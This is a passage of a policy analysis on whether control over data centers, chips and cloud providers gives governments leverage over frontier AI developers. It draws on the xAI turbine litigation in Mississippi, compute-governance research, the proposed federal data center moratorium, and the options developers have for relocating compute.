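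The unions at Lagoona Beach feared this kind of pressure, although in xAI's case it comes from outside the regulator. xAI's value to the military gave officials a stronger argument for keeping the turbines running than they would have for most power plants. A proposed data center is much easier to refuse because it has no military users yet.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. Earthjustice updated its account of the dispute after the first ruling and still described the turbines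 as running 24 hours a day.

No one with the power to refuse has yet done so, so the case does not show whether a refusal would hold, but it does allow a rough estimate of what one would cost xAI. The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. If chips make up the same share of the $20 billion site as in Huang's estimate, they cost about $14 billion and lose about $7.7 million of value a day over a five-year life. An order that left them all without power would therefore cost xAI more than twice the maximum fine, before counting lost customers. The loss would be smaller if the site could draw on the public grid or on turbines that already have a permit.

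The NAACP also wants xAI to install the best available pollution controls, which Earthjustice expects would cut nitrogen oxides by about 90%. These controls would probably cost tens of millions of dollars for a plant of this size, roughly what xAI would lose in one or two weeks without power. If the judge ordered the turbines off until the controls were in place, xAI would have a strong reason to install them quickly rather than move its chips.

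## Whether control over data centers gives control over AI models

By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's older data center in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, the newer one that draws power from the disputed turbines in Southaven. xAI had built both for its own Grok models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from a research organization that tracks chips and data centers, puts the rent at up to $15 billion a year. The rental put another company's models in the same buildings, with the same turbines and neighbors. If the judge ordered the turbines shut off, Anthropic could bear some of the loss even though the NAACP did not sue it.

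Unlike closing a reactor, which stops the thing the regulator considers dangerous, closing a data center stops only the work in that building. The developer still has the model's weights and can load them onto other chips, so the regulator's control over the model depends on how many other chips the developer can get, and how soon.

### What a site permit decides

The permits a data center needs have nothing to do with what its models can do. New York's one-year pause, for example, is meant to produce rules that protect "ratepayers, the environment, the energy grid and communities across the state", according to the announcement quoted in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026).

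If xAI fitted its turbines with the best pollution controls, it could satisfy clean-air law and then train any model it liked. An official who made safety tests of Grok a condition of an air permit would probably lose in court, because courts generally hold agencies to the purposes of the law they are applying. A state can therefore have a great deal of leverage over an operating data center but no lawful way to use it to control the model.

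Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so if a regulator refuses permission to a data center owner, the developer may only have to rent from another. Builders can also move a refused project to the next county or state. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls this a collective action problem that Congress should solve with a national pause.

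### Training a model and running it

To train a frontier model, a developer divides the work among tens of thousands of chips, which usually run for months. Each chip processes some of the data and calculates how the weights should change, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next step. They have to exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them close together on a very fast network.

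A finished model can run on far fewer chips than it was trained on, about 25 H100s in the earlier example, and separate copies can answer different customers without communicating. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that running a model for all its users generally takes many times as much computing as training it. But a developer can spread that work over many sites, and a thief or a small company could run one copy on equipment that no inspector would notice. Engineers can also compress a model to run on cheaper hardware.

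Closing a data center does the most damage while a model is being trained. Even then, the developer loses time more than work, because it regularly saves copies of the partly trained weights and can resume from the latest copy at another site. After training, the regulator can make it harder to offer the model to millions of people, but can no longer prevent its creation by restricting access to chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models will not be enough against the most severe risks, and that governments also need to watch development.

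### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues, 19 researchers including several at OpenAI, made the best-known case for controlling AI through compute. They argue that compute can be detected, withheld and measured, and that very few companies make it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and much harder to count. Some parts of the argument have held up better than others since 2024.

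Outsiders can find many large data centers because the sites need so much power, cooling and construction. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large sites, running or under construction, by July. Their combined capacity equals about 12 million H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, so a list of the largest sites leaves out most of the world's AI compute.

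Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can disconnect other users, and two users cannot have the same computing time at once. Governments have found it harder to keep chips out of a country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Smuggling on that scale seriously weakens an export ban, but it took many buyers several years, and a developer that had to replace a closed data center within weeks could not rely on it.

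Chips are also easy to count, and their published specifications show how much work they can do. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Counting is much less informative when a company uses its chips for several purposes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI could only guess that Google DeepMind, Google's frontier developer, used slightly less than half of that.

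The supply chain remains concentrated, although chip design has become somewhat less so. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics chips above 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes just over 60% of total AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. The figures differ partly because the earlier one left out the other kinds of AI chips that Google and Amazon design. Nearly all the leading designs still depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on ASML's machines.

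A government with influence over these suppliers could do more than close data centers. Sastry and colleagues explore an international register of chips, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that would require several parties to consent to a risky training run. The consent requirement would resemble a British hold point, where the developer needs the regulator's approval to continue. They call these ideas exploratory and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. They also warn that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips, and that some dangerous specialized models need little compute. Better algorithms could gradually weaken the approach by letting developers do the same work with fewer chips.

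### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Because most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, a government could regulate developers through those companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies with banks, which must check who their customers are and block illegal transfers, and with airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding. It proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off the ones that break the rules. For example, a cloud company could refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a required license.

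Large training runs would be hard to hide from the company that bills for them. The frontier model in the earlier example took 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. That is some 32,000 chips running for three months, at a cost of about $140 million if each chip-hour is $2. A customer could divide the job among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it, but a regulator that collected records from all of them could add up the parts.

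Heim and colleagues think a cloud company could probably distinguish training from ordinary use and measure the compute consumed, without reading anything confidential. It could not check which data a customer used, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to their code and data. The cloud company could therefore enforce a regulator's decision about a model, but somebody else would have to make the decision.

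The United States had begun to do this when Heim and colleagues wrote. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. It also required companies to report the location and total power of their large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule on customer checks. The export rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea for data centers that serve Chinese companies, but it gives officials no information about the safety of an American customer's model.

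Ownership has become more concentrated, which makes gatekeeping easier to organize. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government would have to supervise only a handful of companies, all of them American. Yet these companies are poorly placed to be neutral. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing, and Google also competes with it. A cloud company that cuts off its largest customer loses revenue and, if it has invested in that customer, damages its investment. One that competes with the customer may be too willing to cut it off. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a developer's own data centers as well, so that it cannot escape them by calling its computing internal, but the gatekeeper and the customer would then be the same company.

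### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed using data centers to get AI safety legislation. They announced their bill in March 2026, and Sanders's office said it was meant to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version on June 24, with nine cosponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill.

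The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that either has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Nvidia's current racks draw far more than 20 kilowatts.

The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met all of its conditions and expressly ended it, so a strict safety law alone would not be enough. The federal government would have to review AI products and approve them before release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs and get the consent of the communities they affected.

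On the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would also have to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. No country has laws that match the whole list, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world. Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. It would also keep American developers from building abroad.

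The bill sets no fines for illegal construction. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, and a court could presumably order a builder to stop. Enforcement would probably be the easier part, because a gigawatt data center is hard to hide during construction and its owner will need permits again.

A more serious weakness is that no developer could end the ban by making its own models safer. At Sendai, Kyushu Electric knew what it had to build and could restart its reactors after building it. Under the moratorium, a careful developer would wait for Congress as long as a careless one. The bill would give the industry a reason to support legislation, but a company that already owned a lot of compute, as Google does, might not mind a freeze that kept its competitors from catching up.

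Some critics of data center pauses want AI regulated but doubt that pauses will achieve this. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a Brookings Institution essay by Turner Lee and West, argues that pauses will not slow projects already under way and that data centers need lasting accountability. The argument about existing projects is right about most state and local pauses, which exempt sites that already have permits. It fits the federal bill less well, because the bill bars construction from continuing as well as from starting. The broader objection, that a pause does not replace oversight, still applies to the bill. It requires AI products to be "safe and effective" but creates no agency, standard or tests to judge them, so Congress would still have to design the oversight. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine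 Jacobin, similarly calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that will not bring democratic control.

### Existing sites and other countries

The moratorium would leave every running data center open. A developer could keep training on its existing chips, and its models would keep improving as its researchers found better methods. The pressure on the developer would grow over time, because the ban on upgrades would probably stop data center owners from replacing aging chips with faster ones.

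Moving to data centers abroad offers AI developers limited escape from US regulators, because most AI computing is in the United States. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputers by performance and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A newer count by Epoch AI, based on customs records, finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

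That leaves roughly 18% of the compute for all other countries combined. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 18% of that is about 3.6 million, or twice what OpenAI was using. However, little of this compute is idle, and American cloud companies own some of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that a machine's location does not determine who owns or can use it. The US government may be able to influence a data center in Malaysia through its American owner, and a developer in California can rent one in Norway.

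The foreign share could grow if building at home became harder. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that Silicon Valley is exploring whether to move some of its demand abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope to attract it. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that their scheme depended on other countries joining, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever oversight was weakest. The export ban in the moratorium bill is one answer to this, but it is harsh on allies because it would penalize them merely for not adopting laws like America's.

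### Training across distant sites

A developer could also split a training run across several sites, but the sites would have to exchange results constantly. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds, and two sites have to send each other a full set of weights after every step. At 27 minutes per copy, as in the earlier example, the chips would sit idle almost all the time.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In a test with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example, 500 steps would take 83 minutes, long enough for the 27-minute transfer to run in the background.

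Volunteers and small companies have used related methods to train models over the ordinary internet. The largest such run described by early 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about one two-hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the earlier example, and the largest frontier runs have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that internet-based training was about 1,000 times smaller than frontier training but growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. It will probably take longer, because such rapid growth is much harder to sustain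 as the runs get larger.

Large companies are a more immediate concern for a state regulator, because they can link their own sites with dedicated fiber. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it was connecting a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin so that both could work on the same training run. If a developer spread a run evenly over four states and one of them closed its site, the remaining work would take a third longer. All four sites would still be subject to federal law, so distributed training weakens state regulators much more than federal ones.

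### Data centers at sea and in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers on water, out of reach of land-use officials, mostly because power and land are scarce. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and its partner Kinetics agreed in 2025 to convert a ship into a floating data center of 20 to 73 megawatts, which they hope to open in 2027. Samsung's shipbuilding arm has agreed to work with OpenAI on floating designs. Such a ship could leave port as a drilling rig does, and its owner could choose which country's flag it flew. But while it is moored and connected to the shore, the coastal state can cut its power and cables. Even at 73 megawatts, it would have only about a fourteenth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site.

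Plans to put data centers in orbit are more ambitious and less advanced. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centers.

A data center in orbit would avoid local noise complaints but would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what private companies do in space. An American operator also needs federal licenses to launch and to use radio frequencies. Licensing therefore gives the federal government more control over a satellite operator than over the owner of a Texas data center, although licensing officials currently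 review collision risks and radio interference, not AI. If orbital data centers became cheap, counties and states would lose leverage, but national governments would keep most of theirs.

### Measuring how much control a government has

A government's control over a developer through data centers depends on how much of the developer's computing the government could lawfully cut off and how quickly the developer could replace it. The figures below are Epoch AI's rough public estimates of the first factor for two companies at the end of 2025.

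| Developer | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Largest known concentration in one state | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | About 500,000, at Amazon's Indiana campus | Up to half |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | About 550,000, in Memphis, Tennessee | About 80–90% |

By this measure Tennessee had more physical control over xAI than Indiana had over Anthropic, though neither state has a law that would let it use that control to judge a model. The shares also change quickly. If Anthropic had added the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and nothing else, Indiana's share would have fallen to about 38%, and Tennessee would have gained a share of about 23%.

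The same rental is evidence of how easily a developer could replace lost computing power. With one contract, Anthropic obtained computing power equal to almost a third of its estimated total a few months earlier. But it had to find a competitor with a whole data center to spare, and Epoch AI thinks it may have paid well above the normal price. The market offers few such opportunities. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and data center operators were filling new capacity as soon as builders finished it (Cawley, 2026, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*). However, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

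OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Growth this fast changes which refusals by a regulator hurt a developer most. A developer that has one million H100-equivalents and expects to have four million in a year has yet to add three-quarters of that expected compute.

| Refusal (simplified example) | Compute after one year | Shortfall against plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | None |
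| One state closes a site with 500,000, and all planned additions elsewhere continue | 3.5 million | 12.5% |
| A national freeze stops all additions, and exports of chips stop too | 1 million | 75% |

The developer that lost half its chips would be back to its original million in three to four months. Those months could do it serious harm, because it would have to choose between serving customers and training its next model, but a single state could not hold it back for long. Under the freeze, a developer would lose nothing on the first day, but by the end of the year it would have missed out on three million additional chips, six times as many as the first developer lost. The objection that a moratorium leaves existing sites running is therefore weaker than it sounds while the industry is growing this fast, though it will become stronger if growth slows. The result also depends on the export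 ban, without which the developer could place some of those additional chips abroad.

A regulator would need better data than these estimates to know how much leverage it has. It would have to know which sites each developer uses, how much of the work at each is training, what the contracts require if a site closes, and how much spare capacity other owners could offer within a month. Epoch AI had to infer Anthropic's total partly from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor. The reporting rule that President Trump revoked would have given the government the location and size of large clusters, but not the contracts.
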